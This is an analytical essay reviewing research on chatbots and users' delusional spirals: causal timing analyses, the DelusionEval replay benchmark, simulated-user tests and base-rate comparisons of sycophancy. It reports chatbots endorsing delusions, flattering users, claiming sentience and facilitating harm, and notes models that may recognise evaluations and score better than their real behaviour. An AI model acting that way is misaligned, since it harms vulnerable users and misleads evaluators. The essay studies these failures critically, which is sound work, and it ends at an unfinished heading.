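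Mehta and colleagues conclude that users tend to start sharp rises in delusion and chatbots tend to prolong them. The numbers support this if "prolong" mainly means that a chatbot keeps repeating its own earlier claims. This is close to Helen Toner's description of chatbots as improv machines that stay within a scene. This repetition also suggests that training a chatbot to resist a deluded user is not enough, because it will sometimes go along with the delusion and must then be able to contradict what it said. Mehta and colleagues recommend testing for that ability separately.

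The conclusion is about how often delusional messages occur, not how extreme they are. A claim to have found new mathematics and a claim that security agencies are watching each count as one delusional message. Brooks's remark about "a 2D approach to a 4D world" probably wouldn't count as delusional, so in this model ChatGPT's inflated answer would appear unprompted. The average pattern across 19 people also can't show who escalated a particular conversation.

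### Prediction and influence

The test relies on Granger causality. One series of events "Granger-causes" another if its past improves predictions of the other's future beyond what the other's own past allows. A falling barometer Granger-causes storms, for example, although it doesn't produce them. Mehta and colleagues say their estimates are not definitive evidence of causal influence, and in their online summary they call the results "consistent with feedback loops". They consider it highly unethical to try to produce delusions in people experimentally, so they use timing as the next best evidence.

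An event that the log doesn't record could affect what both the user and the chatbot say. For example, a user might read an article about hidden messages in pi and come back with leading questions that aren't themselves delusional. The chatbot answers with a delusional claim, and the user then states the same belief outright. The chatbot's claim came first and predicts the user's, but the user may have believed it since reading the article.

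Labeling errors could also make an echo look like an influence, even if a chatbot only ever echoes its user. In the hand check, Gemini missed about one in five of the user messages that people considered delusional. When it misses one, it may still flag the chatbot's reply, which echoes the same delusion. At error rates like those, a user message that Gemini labeled normal has about a 3% chance of being delusional, but the chance rises to about 21% if Gemini flagged the reply, assuming that the two errors are independent. The flag is then evidence that the user was already deluded, and because delusional messages come in runs, it also helps to predict the user's next one. The statistical model would count this as influence from the chatbot. Nobody knows how much of the measured effect arises in this way.

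Gemini was also given the three preceding messages when it labelled each one. If the chatbot has just written something delusional, Gemini may flag a user's "Yes, go on" because of that context. The labels of neighbouring messages would then be correlated even if the user believed none of it. Most of the estimated influence between user and chatbot falls within a turn or two, which is roughly the span of context Gemini was given. Mehta and colleagues could check for this by relabelling a sample of messages without the context.

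The version without chatbot influence is also a narrow form of the echo account. It gives each user one fixed baseline and resets all accumulated influence at the start of every conversation, even though people's convictions persist between chats. Within a conversation, the user's own momentum fades quickly, with a half-life of 2.4 turns in the earlier version. If a user was well in March and deluded in May, a single baseline will be too high for March and too low for May, and the statistical model can only attribute the difference to recent messages. The test therefore counts against an echo account in which a user's earlier state has only a brief effect, but it doesn't rule out one in which an illness develops over weeks and the chatbot goes along with it.

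### Nineteen people and two sets of estimates

The estimates come from 19 people, so they may be less precise than the total of almost 400,000 messages suggests. All participants share the same decay rates, so the largest logs influence those rates most, and two logs supply nearly half of the messages. The half-lives may largely describe two very long conversations.

The estimate of users' influence on chatbots is especially unstable. It was 2.57 in the earlier version and 5.68 in the revised one, which uses a more accurate numerical method to account for differences between participants. The earlier version's 95% confidence interval, −3.16 to 8.31, included zero, although the text described all four pathways as significant. Users almost certainly influence chatbots, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

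In the earlier estimates, a delusional message from the chatbot has slightly more total influence on the user's later messages than a user's delusional message has on the chatbot's (0.92 to 0.76). In the revised estimates, the user has more total influence. In both, the chatbot's influence on the user fades more slowly than the user's influence on the chatbot, and the chatbot's influence on itself lasts much longer than either. These findings about duration deserve more confidence than any conclusion about which side influences the other more.

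The sample also leaves out users who received the same delusional replies but dismissed them, so the estimates may overstate how strongly chatbots influence people in general.

### Cause or amplification

An experiment provides better evidence than the logs that chatbots can change what people believe. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover a hidden rule while talking to a chatbot. The default replies of a popular chatbot had much the same effect as showing people only evidence that confirmed their guess. Participants became more confident but got no closer to the right answer. Nobody develops a delusion in such a task, but the result is hard to explain if chatbot replies have no effect on users' beliefs.

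A strong argument from psychiatrists who are sceptical of "AI psychosis" is that influencing a belief is different from causing an illness. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, a clinical review, considers it equally plausible that people who are already vulnerable start using chatbots intensively, which then makes their condition worse. Heavy use would then be associated with delusions even if chatbots had never made a healthy person ill. Augustin and colleagues, who are more sympathetic to the idea of a spiral, agree that no reported case has established a causal relationship. In their account of the first published clinical case, the patient stopped taking antipsychotic medication, went back to the chatbot and relapsed, so either change could explain the relapse.

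Hospital records also leave open whether the user or the chatbot drives the escalation. A study of 215,712 patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center found that AI-related psychosis was rare and most common in people having their first psychotic episode, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). First-episode patients made up 61% of the cases, as Dolan (2026) reports in *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*. That share could be high because people who were becoming ill anyway happened to have a chatbot to talk to, or because chatbots triggered psychosis in people who had never had it.

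Sceptics can also doubt that a less agreeable chatbot would have helped. Clinicians have long known that contradicting a patient's delusion is not an effective treatment, and Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that users might have persisted whatever the chatbot wrote. But a chatbot can avoid both contradicting and endorsing a delusion. Although Carlbring and Andersson are sceptical about a new illness, they want chatbots to acknowledge distress without validating the belief, and to encourage users to seek help. They also accept that interactivity may change the risk, because a chatbot, unlike a film, can agree with the user.

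Even if the sceptics are right about where delusions come from, they may underestimate the harm that chatbots do. Mehta and colleagues cite a 2004 study in which 11% of healthy adults scored higher for delusional ideas than the average hospital patient with psychotic symptoms. The patients were more preoccupied and distressed by their ideas and held them more firmly. A chatbot could therefore do serious damage without introducing any false ideas, by turning an odd belief that someone could have lived with into one that takes up 14 hours a day. Hamilton Morrin, a psychosis researcher at King's College London, makes a similarly limited claim in Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*. He thinks the feedback loop may "deepen and sustain delusions in a way we have not seen before".

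The 19 logs fit amplification better than they fit a chatbot that only echoes the user or one that makes healthy people ill. The thousands of messages on one subject are direct evidence of preoccupation, and the chatbots' tendency to build on their own claims would help keep the conversation on that subject. The logs are much weaker evidence that the same users would have been well without a chatbot.

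Researchers cannot ethically run an experiment that randomly exposes users to replies endorsing their delusions, but the natural randomness in chatbot replies could partly replace it. A chatbot given the same conversation twice may endorse a delusion only once. Researchers could rerun the original chatbot many times at each point in a conversation to estimate how likely an endorsement was. They could then compare what users wrote after an endorsement with what they wrote when one was equally likely but did not occur. This would require the original model with the same hidden instructions and memories, and it would still leave out whatever the user was doing away from the screen.

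The chatbot's side of the loop is much easier to study. Without putting anyone at risk, a researcher can delete a chatbot's earlier delusional replies from a saved conversation, or reword the user's last message to sound less certain, and see whether the chatbot's next reply changes.

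## Replaying real conversations with other models

A log shows how one chatbot replied to one user, but not whether a different chatbot would have done better. To test this by replay, a researcher gives another model the opening part of a real conversation, lets it write the next reply and scores the result. This shows only whether the other model would have replied differently given the same conversation so far.

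### The newspaper's trial on the Brooks log

Hill and Freedman tried this in 2025. According to the methods note in DT Next, they sent excerpts of Brooks's conversation to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each excerpt contained fewer than 20 messages and ended with one from Brooks, which the new model had to answer. The reporters used the companies' programming interfaces (APIs), which let software developers send text to a model without using the chatbot's website or app.

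The reporters describe one passage in which Brooks wrote that he had never doubted the chatbot, was obsessed with the conversation and hadn't eaten that day. Like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini both confirmed his breakthroughs and encouraged him to eat. The reporters say both models responded similarly to ChatGPT wherever the models entered the conversation, but they don't say how many entry points they tried or how they judged similarity.

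The content of the messages is a likelier explanation for this result than the length of the conversation, since each model received ChatGPT's praise as if it were its own earlier replies. Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's behaviour at Anthropic, told the newspaper that chatbots can have difficulty recognising that a long conversation has become absurd. But length can't explain this result, because Claude had fewer than 20 messages to read, about half an hour of conversation at Brooks's average pace.

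The reporters wanted to see how likely other chatbots would have been to entertain Brooks's delusions. Their trial shows that Claude and Gemini would have continued a delusion already under way, but not whether they would have started one. The most informative place for a replay would be Brooks's remark about "a 2D approach to a 4D world", where the flattery began. If Claude and Gemini had flattered him there too, the earlier conversation would not explain it. The reporters don't say whether they tried this.

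### How DelusionEval works

Moore and colleagues turned replay into a standard test, DelusionEval, using the logs of 18 users from their earlier collection. It has four steps:

1. **Cut the logs into windows.** The researchers divide each conversation into overlapping windows of up to 20 messages, leaving out conversations with fewer than ten.
2. **Choose the windows.** For each of 16 chatbot behaviours, taken from the codes in their earlier study, they look for the windows in which the original chatbot showed it most often, starting with the top 10%. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, rates the candidates, favouring those that clearly show the behaviour and make sense without the earlier conversation. Eight members of the team then read the windows and keep up to 50 per behaviour. This produces 677 windows but only 589 different conversation histories, because some windows serve for several behaviours.
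3. **Generate new replies.** At each user message in a window, the model under test receives the original conversation up to that point and writes one reply.
4. **Score the replies.** GPT-5.1 reads each reply, along with everything before it in the window, and decides whether it shows the behaviour for which the researchers chose the window, using the scoring method of the earlier study.

The new model's replies are never added to the conversation. Suppose that at the third user message, the new model replies that the discovery isn't real and suggests calling a friend. At the fourth, it still receives a history in which the original chatbot celebrated the discovery and the user thanked it. The user's later messages stay fixed, so a window of 20 messages produces about ten separate replies rather than a new conversation. DelusionEval therefore can't show whether one firm answer would have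 ended the spiral or started an argument.

The tested model also has to continue from replies it didn't write. Anthropic uses the same technique, which it calls prefilling, and compares it to steering a ship that is already moving. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that some models might never reach that point in their own conversations. The scores are therefore better evidence of whether a model can recover from another chatbot's mistakes than of how often it would make them itself.

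GPT-5.1's judgements are about as reliable as those in the earlier study. In an appendix, Moore and colleagues report that it agreed with human majority labels on overlapping test messages with a kappa of .509, against .562 for Gemini. They don't report a new human check of its labels on the replayed replies. Since GPT-5.1 comes from OpenAI, it might also be lenient towards other OpenAI models. OpenAI and Google both supported the research.

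### Results by category

Moore and colleagues group the 16 behaviours into five categories. The table shows results for the original transcripts and six of the tested models, rounded to whole percentages. Where the researchers don't give a model's total for a category, the figure is the average of the model's rates for the individual behaviours, weighted by the number of messages.

| Source of the replies | Delusional | Sycophancy | Relationship | Facilitates harm | Discourages harm |
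|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original transcripts | 86% | 62% | 67% | 12% | 25% |
| GPT-4o, rerun | 50% | 36% | 36% | 7% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4 | 16% | 21% | 11% | under 1% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28% | 27% | 27% | 4% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 30% | 38% | 3% | 29% |
| Grok 4.20 | 70% | 36% | 53% | 12% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 29% | 20% | 22% | 1% | 12% |

A high figure is bad in every column except the last. The "relationship" category covers romantic interest, platonic affection and claims of a unique connection with the user.

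Delusional behaviour fell from 86.2% in the original transcripts to 50.3% when GPT-4o answered again and 15.6% with GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026. This category combines four behaviours that vary greatly in seriousness. GPT-5.4 endorsed a delusion in only 1.2% of its replies in the windows chosen for that behaviour, but used metaphysical themes, such as awakening, in 41.1% in the windows chosen for those. Most of its 15.6% is therefore mystical language. The models differ much more widely on endorsing delusions alone: 12.3% for Claude Opus 4.7, 19.4% for Qwen3.5-397B, 32.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 36.7% for GPT-4o and 62.3% for Grok 4.20.

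GPT-5.4 did worse on sentience, which it claimed or implied in 13.9% of its replies in the relevant windows. One user wrote, "I told you originally I would make you feel things". GPT-5.4 agreed and called this perhaps "the most important thing anyone has said to me". The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini replied to the same message that it doesn't have feelings in the human sense.

Newer and larger models were not consistently better. GPT-4o had a much higher delusional rate than the older GPT-4 Turbo (32.3%). Claude Opus 4.7 had about twice the relationship rate of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 (27.0% against 13.6%). Letting GPT-5.4 reason at length before replying lowered its delusional rate by only 2.6 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance.

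Qwen3.5-397B's reasoning text suggests one way such reasoning can fail. A user wanted to travel the world telling people about the chatbot's "inception" and urging them to honour their own AI's autonomy. Qwen's reasoning treated the exchange as established fiction in which the chatbot could be alive but shouldn't claim scientific sentience. Its reply called her plan "the mission I was born for". She may have meant what she wrote, and the distinction between fiction and fact appeared only in reasoning that a user might never read.

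A model can score low on harmful behaviour and still handle a conversation badly, because a bland or confused reply can avoid endorsing a delusion without helping a user who is in danger. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, had the lowest sycophancy rate of all the models (9.9%) and a delusional rate of about 13%, below GPT-5.4's. But it discouraged harm in only 5.0% of the replies where the researchers looked for this, compared with 63.2% for GPT-5.4.

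### Why the same model looked better the second time

GPT-4o produced at least 64% of the original replies, yet its delusional rate was 36 percentage points lower when it answered again. The way the researchers chose the windows would produce such a gap even if the model had not changed.

Suppose a chatbot endorses a delusion in half of its replies at a certain kind of moment, at random. A researcher collects 1,000 of these replies and keeps only the 500 or so that endorse a delusion, so the rate among them is 100%. When the same chatbot answers the messages that led to those replies again, its rate returns to about 50%, and it appears to have improved greatly although it hasn't changed.

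DelusionEval selects whole windows instead of single replies, which weakens the effect of selection but doesn't remove it. The selection was strong. In Moore and colleagues' earlier study, chatbots endorsed a delusion in 29.4% of their messages to the average user and expressed romantic interest in 9.1%. In the windows chosen for those behaviours, the original rates are 85.4% and 90.8%. The two studies used different judges and averaging methods, but these can't plausibly explain such large gaps.

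The researchers write in their summary that the gap is expected because they deliberately selected harmful conversations. They add that ChatGPT's hidden instructions, its memory of other conversations, or a different version of GPT-4o may explain the rest. The rerun used a version from November 2024, and OpenAI changed the model repeatedly after that. If selection accounts for the whole gap, 50.3% is a fair estimate of how GPT-4o behaves at these points, and the original 86.2% was partly due to chance. If the missing instructions and memories matter, the rerun understates how often ChatGPT behaved this way with real users. Rerunning GPT-4o on randomly chosen windows would help separate these explanations, because selection couldn't cause any gap that remained.

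Comparing reruns with each other is much safer, since no rerun reply influenced the choice of windows. GPT-4o's delusional rate was 34.7 percentage points higher than GPT-5.4's (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 41.6, allowing for differences between users). When any one user was left out, the difference stayed between 33.3 and 36.1 points. OpenAI had earlier also found an improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5, which experts judged to give 39% fewer undesired responses in difficult mental health conversations.

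Even this comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-4o. It did badly in some of the windows by chance, but in others because it was particularly weak there, and those weaknesses appear again in a rerun. GPT-5.4 may have different weaknesses, which would rarely show up in logs from GPT-4o's users. A collection of GPT-5.4's own worst conversations would be a harder test for it.

The selection has the opposite effect on the rates for discouraging harm, because the researchers chose windows in which the original chatbot had discouraged it. A rerun should therefore look worse than the original. GPT-4o's did, but only slightly (22% against 25%), and GPT-5.4's 63% is more impressive for that reason. The rates for facilitating harm are less certain than the others, because the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 is based on eight users and has a confidence interval of 0 to 15.2 points.

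Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes a similar replay. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview continue real conversations in which older Claude models had been sycophantic. Both newer models were less sycophantic. This is good evidence of improvement only if the older models also wrote new replies to the same conversations. A comparison with their original replies would favor the newer models, because Anthropic chose the conversations for the sycophancy in those replies.

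### The effect of a longer history

The main DelusionEval test uses short windows because the researchers had to remove identifying details by hand. In a separate experiment, they added earlier messages from the same conversation before each window. In the windows chosen to test whether models discourage self-harm, GPT-5.4 failed to do so in 30.0% of its replies with no added messages and 41.1% with 350.

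These figures cover only GPT-5.4, the model that did best in the main test at discouraging harm. A failure isn't necessarily a dangerous reply, because the researchers scored a reply to every user message in a window, and some of those messages may not have called for discouragement. The increase is therefore more informative than either rate, if the two sets of messages are comparable.

The 41.1% and 30.0% figures may not be directly comparable, because they come from different sets of windows. The researchers calculated the 41.1% using only windows with 350 earlier messages, which come from well into long conversations. The 30.0% also includes windows from near the start. Users who had already written for hours may have been in a worse state or expressed themselves less directly, and GPT-5.4 might have done worse with their messages at any context length. Moore and colleagues also ran an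 analysis that kept the same windows throughout for violence and delusional behaviour, but they report none for self-harm.

Another explanation is that a longer history simply contains more bad examples to copy. To check this, the researchers fitted the equation

$$y = \alpha + \beta_d\frac{N}{100} + \beta_p\frac{p}{0.1} + \varepsilon$$

where $y$ is 1 if the reply shows the behaviour and 0 if not, $N$ is the number of extra messages, $p$ is the share of the chatbot's earlier replies that show the same behaviour, and $\varepsilon$ is the error. The coefficient $\beta_d$ gives the effect of 100 more messages when that share stays the same. Delusional behaviour rose by about 4 percentage points per 100 messages and relationship behaviour by about 6, while discouraging harm fell by about 4. Sycophancy and facilitating harm showed no clear change. Length therefore seems to matter beyond the proportion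 of bad examples, although the equation doesn't adjust for differences between the users who had long and short conversations.

A 20-message test probably gives too favourable a result for GPT-5.4. At Brooks's pace, even 350 messages would cover only about ten of his 300 hours of conversation.

Some models, however, respond more safely when given a longer history. In *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) replayed an invented conversation in which a researcher played Lee, a user who came to believe that reality was a computer simulation. They gave five models no history, the first 50 turns or all 116, followed by test messages about matters such as stopping psychiatric medication. Human raters scored each reply for risk and safety from 0 to 3. GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 2.12 with the full conversation. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2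 became safer as the history grew, and sometimes took responsibility for the earlier replies before trying to redirect Lee.

The contrast with GPT-5.4 may come from the models or the messages. Lee's story escalated steadily and the test messages were openly alarming, so more history made his illness easier to recognise. Real users send many messages like "Of course" or "I love you", which are less likely to make a model change course. Nicholls and colleagues also collected only one reply for most combinations of model, history and message. A short test can miss good behaviour as well as bad, so researchers need to vary the length to find out which it misses.

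### What users see and what an API returns

All these replays went through APIs, but people in delusional spirals mostly use a website or an app. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested whether this makes a difference. They wrote up conversations that began with 14 opening messages about subjects such as vaccine conspiracies, delusions of grandeur and home-made physics, with another language model, Kimi K2, playing the user for 20 turns. Research assistants copied Kimi K2's messages into the ChatGPT website by hand and pasted the answers back, while software ran the same procedure through the API. Testing ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 both ways produced 56 conversations. Two research assistants graded every reply for good behaviours, such as pushing back, and bad ones, such as reinforcing a delusion.

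ChatGPT-4o's bad behaviour was nearly twice as intense through the API as on the website, where the model referred users to outside help 40 times as often. ChatGPT-5 differed less and did somewhat worse on the website. OpenAI's documentation presents the API versions as equivalent to the website's models for evaluation, so a researcher would have had no warning of these differences.

The ChatGPT-4o result suggests that a replay through an API could overestimate real behaviour, as well as underestimate it, as Moore and colleagues suggest it may. The comparison can't establish what happened in the original logs, because Kirgis and colleagues tested the website in October 2025, after a period of criticism and changes, and used temporary chats without memory. They also had only 14 conversations for each combination of model and interface, and the two graders agreed only moderately on individual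 behaviours (a correlation of 0.41).

A model's behaviour can also change while its name in the API stays the same. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October results for ChatGPT-5 with an August run of the same opening messages, both graded by GPT-5. The model showed about ten times as much bad behaviour as good in August, and roughly the reverse in October. DelusionEval specifies dated model versions where it can, which makes its results easier to repeat, but those may not be the versions that ChatGPT's users are talking to.

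### Simulated users

Some studies invent the user instead of replaying a real conversation. Spiral-Bench, the test on which Kirgis and colleagues based theirs, has one model play the user and another the chatbot, so the user's next message can respond to what the chatbot wrote. *AI Psychosis* (2026) makes the simulated user more realistic by giving GPT-5 examples of a real Reddit user's writing and telling it to reply in that style. In other studies, the user follows a script. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) takes its user through set phases, from ordinary use to fixed and grandiose beliefs. Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, sent the same 30 messages, one a day, to 15 models. Claude Haiku 4.5 described the user's experiences in clinical terms by day 3 and immediately advised him to step away from the chatbot. Two versions of GPT-5.1 eventually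 recognised the illness but never gave that advice, and four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, never recognised it at all. In this study, each model had to continue from its own earlier replies, which DelusionEval doesn't require.

Invented users are also useful for testing remedies. According to Moore and colleagues, *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) used simulated delusional conversations to measure how well various interventions lower delusion rates. But invented users may not behave like people. In one of Kirgis and colleagues' conversations, the simulated user agreed to call a crisis line, then kept chatting from the ambulance and the hospital. ChatGPT-5 responded positively throughout.

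Automated tests and replayed conversations can give very different impressions of the same model. In tests where one model played the user, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70–85% lower than Opus 4.1 for sycophancy and for encouraging delusions. But when Anthropic replayed real conversations in which Claude might have been sycophantic, Opus 4.5 corrected course appropriately only 10% of the time, compared with 37% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Anthropic hadn't filtered these conversations for bad replies, so some may have needed little correction, but it attributes the low score partly to its decision to make Opus 4.5 push back less, because users could find Haiku's pushback excessive. Opus 4.5 did much better on replayed conversations about suicide, self-harm and other mental health struggles, responding appropriately 91% of the time, compared with 36% for Opus 4.1.

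### Models released since

DelusionEval's published results stop at models from the first half of 2026. Anthropic has reported mixed results for its later models, using other tests. In June 2026, it reported that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had got worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and that changes to the hidden instructions on its website largely fixed the problem. In July, it reported that Claude Opus 5's results on user wellbeing were comparable to those of Opus 4.8. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again found that the website's safety instructions helped. A replay through the API without those instructions would not show this improvement.

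Other researchers can apply to run DelusionEval on newer models. Stanford University's *DelusionEval Data Use Agreement* (2026) restricts the anonymised conversations to non-commercial research. The release has 725 windows and 18 behaviours, but the published results used only 677 windows and 16 behaviours, so new scores are comparable with them only if they use the same subset.

Newer models may also be better at recognising a test. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but also that its internal representations appear to largely distinguish evaluations from real use. Anthropic has so far seen only modest effects on behaviour. DelusionEval may be easy to recognise as a test because its anonymisation software replaced names with invented full names, sometimes with professional titles, that look out of place in a casual chat. If a model replies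 more carefully when it detects such signs, its score will be better than its behaviour with real users warrants.

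## Comparing the rates with ordinary conversations

Adler, and separately Moore and colleagues, counted how often chatbots agreed with, praised or encouraged users in delusional spirals. Neither published how often the same chatbots did this with other users. Without that base rate, a reader can't tell whether the chatbots treated these users differently.

### One log and two possible base rates

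*Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals* (Zeff, 2025) reports that Adler found "unwavering agreement" in more than 85% of a sample of 200 of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. Suppose that ChatGPT shows unwavering agreement in 80% of its messages to ordinary users. Hundreds of millions of people would then be getting nearly the same treatment as Brooks, and hardly any of them come to believe that they have broken the internet's encryption, so the rate of agreement couldn't explain why he did.

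If the ordinary rate is instead 20%, Brooks would have received more than four times as much agreement as other people, which would be a plausible explanation for what went wrong. We can't tell from his log alone which case is true, because it would be the same in both.

Even if ChatGPT also agrees constantly in ordinary conversations, that agreement could still cause spirals. It might do little to most users and a lot of harm to a few, just as peanuts are harmless to most people but dangerous to someone who is allergic. In that case, reducing it would prevent some spirals. But it couldn't explain why one user spiralled and another didn't. That difference would have to come from something else, such as the user's health, the beliefs that the chatbot agreed with, or the amount of conversation.

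Similar rates of agreement can produce very different numbers of agreeing replies. At a rate of 85%, about 4,250 of the 5,000 replies Brooks received would have agreed with him. Someone who received ten replies a day for the same 21 days, at a rate of 80%, would have received 168 that agreed.

Base rates can also mislead in the opposite direction. Chatbots probably endorse delusions in a tiny fraction of ordinary messages, but that is mainly because few users write anything delusional. A chatbot with a low overall rate might still endorse every delusion it receives. A more useful rate would be how often the chatbot endorses a false belief when a user states one.

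### Published rates for ChatGPT

The closest thing to a base rate for Adler's figures comes from the study that produced his classifiers. Phang and colleagues ran their first set of classifiers on 398,707 ChatGPT conversations from October and November 2024. That set doesn't cover agreement or uniqueness, and they give the rates only in a bar chart. The chatbot asked personal questions much more often than it used pet names. Most of the classifiers fired three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text ones, so a behaviour may have no single base rate even within one service.

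The first set is more useful for checking the study of 19 users because it includes a classifier for claims of sentience. OpenAI could supply a base rate for Moore and colleagues' figure of 21.2% by publishing the number behind one bar. The base rate would be rough because Moore and colleagues' code is broader than OpenAI's question, which covers only whether the chatbot claims to be sentient.

For the second set, which probably includes Adler's categories, Phang and colleagues chart rates per conversation, not per message, from the 31,857 conversations in their 28-day trial. If a classifier flagged 20% of replies at random, it would flag 89% of conversations with ten replies. A bar near 90% could therefore represent a message rate far below Adler's.

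An average over all users is also a poor comparison for someone like Brooks. Most of the heavy voice users whom Phang and colleagues followed rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers, but a few triggered them in more than half of their conversations. Among people with at least 14 days of use, the rates stayed level or fell over time for most and rose for a minority. This is some evidence that heavy use alone doesn't usually lead to escalation, although the classifiers measured emotional content, not delusions.

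*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports percentages for single messages from the same trial, based on a further set of classifiers for supportive and unsupportive behaviour. Among participants who typed to ChatGPT with its default settings, 47.4% of its messages to the average person were empathetic and 15.5% validated the person's feelings. The classifiers also found reminders about emotional self-care in 27.4% of messages. That seems high given that about a third of the participants had practical topics such as budgeting, so the classifiers may have flagged too much.

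These participants used ChatGPT much less than Brooks did. They typed to it for an average of 4.35 minutes a day. The heaviest user in the trial, including those who spoke to it, averaged less than 28 minutes, about a thirtieth of Brooks's 14 hours.

The Washington Post took a simpler approach in November 2025, analysing 47,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had made public by creating links to them and that the Internet Archive had preserved. ChatGPT began its replies with some version of "yes" ten times as often as with some version of "no", according to the extract on beSpacific. Gizmodo reports about 17,500 "yes" replies. One conversation can contain several such replies, so this doesn't mean that ChatGPT agreed in 37% of the conversations.

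Gizmodo goes too far in describing these replies as reaffirming users' beliefs. "Yes" is the correct answer to many questions, and a reply that began "No, you're not crazy" would count as a disagreement. But the count doesn't require a language model to interpret the messages, so anyone with Brooks's log could repeat it in a few minutes. A ratio far above ten to one would be direct but crude evidence that ChatGPT agreed with him unusually often. The comparison would still depend on which chats people choose to share.

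### Published rates for Claude

Anthropic measured sycophancy in ordinary use with a random sample of 1 million conversations with Claude from March and April 2026. It kept about 639,000, each from a different user, and found roughly 38,000 in which the user wanted personal guidance, such as whether to take a job. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these guidance conversations. The rate was 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality.

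Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the conversations, and researchers checked a small subset by hand. The judge assessed whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit, and spoke frankly regardless of what the person wanted to hear. Claude would fail, for example, if it agreed that someone's partner was "definitely gaslighting" them after hearing only one side. This definition of sycophancy is much narrower than Moore and colleagues', which counts even summaries as sycophantic.

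Many of the 19 users' conversations had mystical themes, so those should be compared with spiritual conversations, where the base rate is about four times the average. Brooks's theory of numbers doesn't fit any of Anthropic's nine subjects well, and most of his messages wouldn't count as requests for personal guidance.

The user's behaviour also affects the rate. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where people pushed back and 9% of those where they didn't. People with a strong belief may well push back more, so some of the excess agreement in a harmful log could come from how the user argued. A fair comparison would need ordinary conversations in which users pushed back just as hard.

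*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) measured something closer to delusion. The researchers, most of whom work at Anthropic or have worked with its data, used an automated tool to rate 1.5 million Claude conversations without reading them. One category, "reality distortion potential", covered conversations that could lead the user to form distorted beliefs. They found severe cases in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of these cases, Claude confirmed elaborate stories of persecution or users' claims to a grand spiritual identity.

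A conversation with this potential may leave the user's beliefs unchanged, so Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the distortion had happened, such as a user acting on a conspiracy theory that Claude had validated. They found these signs in 0.048% of conversations. They could have missed many cases, because people don't always tell a chatbot what they did next.

Neither figure is the share of people who have delusional spirals. Privacy restrictions limited the researchers to one conversation at a time, so they couldn't follow a belief from one conversation to the next. In this kind of analysis, the largest of the 19 harmful logs would look like 984 separate cases, many of them probably harmless.

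The rates also change over time. In conversations users submitted as feedback, Sharma and colleagues found that moderate or severe potential for distorted beliefs, values or actions rose between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. They don't know why, and a change in who submits feedback could explain it. If ChatGPT's behaviour changed as well, the rates from its conversations in late 2024 may differ from what was normal when Brooks was using it.

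### OpenAI's estimate of psychosis and mania

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.01% of messages contain such signs. These figures may leave out people like Brooks, because OpenAI focused first on psychosis and mania and lists isolated delusions as a less severe signal. Someone with one fixed belief and no other symptoms might not be counted.

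OpenAI doesn't give the number of conversations it examined or the error rate of its detection system, and when so few users are affected, even a small error rate can change the estimate a lot. The company acknowledges in a footnote that a system sensitive enough to be useful will produce some false positives. If the system catches 90% of the affected users and wrongly flags 0.05% of the others, a measured rate of 0.07% would mean a true rate of about 0.02%, or fewer than 180,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users instead of 560,000. If it wrongly flags nobody but misses half of the affected users, the true rate would be 0.14%.

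OpenAI also doesn't report how often ChatGPT gave unsatisfactory replies in difficult mental health conversations before or after an update to GPT-5, a base rate that would be more useful for judging the harmful logs. It reports that the update reduced such replies by 65% in real use, which could be a fall from 60% to 21% or from 3% to about 1%.

### Which comparisons are fair

The table pairs rates from the harmful logs with the nearest published rates for ordinary use.

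| Harmful logs | Ordinary use | Same model? | Same definition? | Same unit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot affirms or encourages: 65% | Chatbot is empathetic: 47% (Fang and colleagues) | Mostly | No | Yes |
| Chatbot is sycophantic: over 70% | Chatbot is sycophantic: 9% (Anthropic) | No | No | No |
| User shows delusional thinking: 15.5% | User shows possible psychosis or mania: 0.01% (OpenAI) | Unclear | No | Roughly |

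The first pair of rates gives the fairest comparison. Both are the share of a chatbot's messages that showed the behavior, averaged across users, and most of the messages in both came from GPT-4o. The comparison suggests that warmth is common in ordinary conversations too, and that 65% is less striking than it first appears. It can't show that chatbots were 18 percentage points more affirming in the harmful logs, because affirmation overlaps with empathy but a reply can praise an idea without being empathetic.

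The gap in the second pair is large, but the two studies used the same term for different things. The difference in units can't explain the gap. Anthropic counted a conversation if it included any sycophantic behaviour, so its rate per message would probably be lower than 9%. The definitions, the models and the users could all contribute, and the published figures aren't enough to separate their effects.

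The third gap, a factor of about 1,500, was inevitable because Moore and colleagues excluded logs that didn't appear to show delusions. It confirms that the 19 users were unusual, which is why Moore and colleagues studied them.

### A matched comparison

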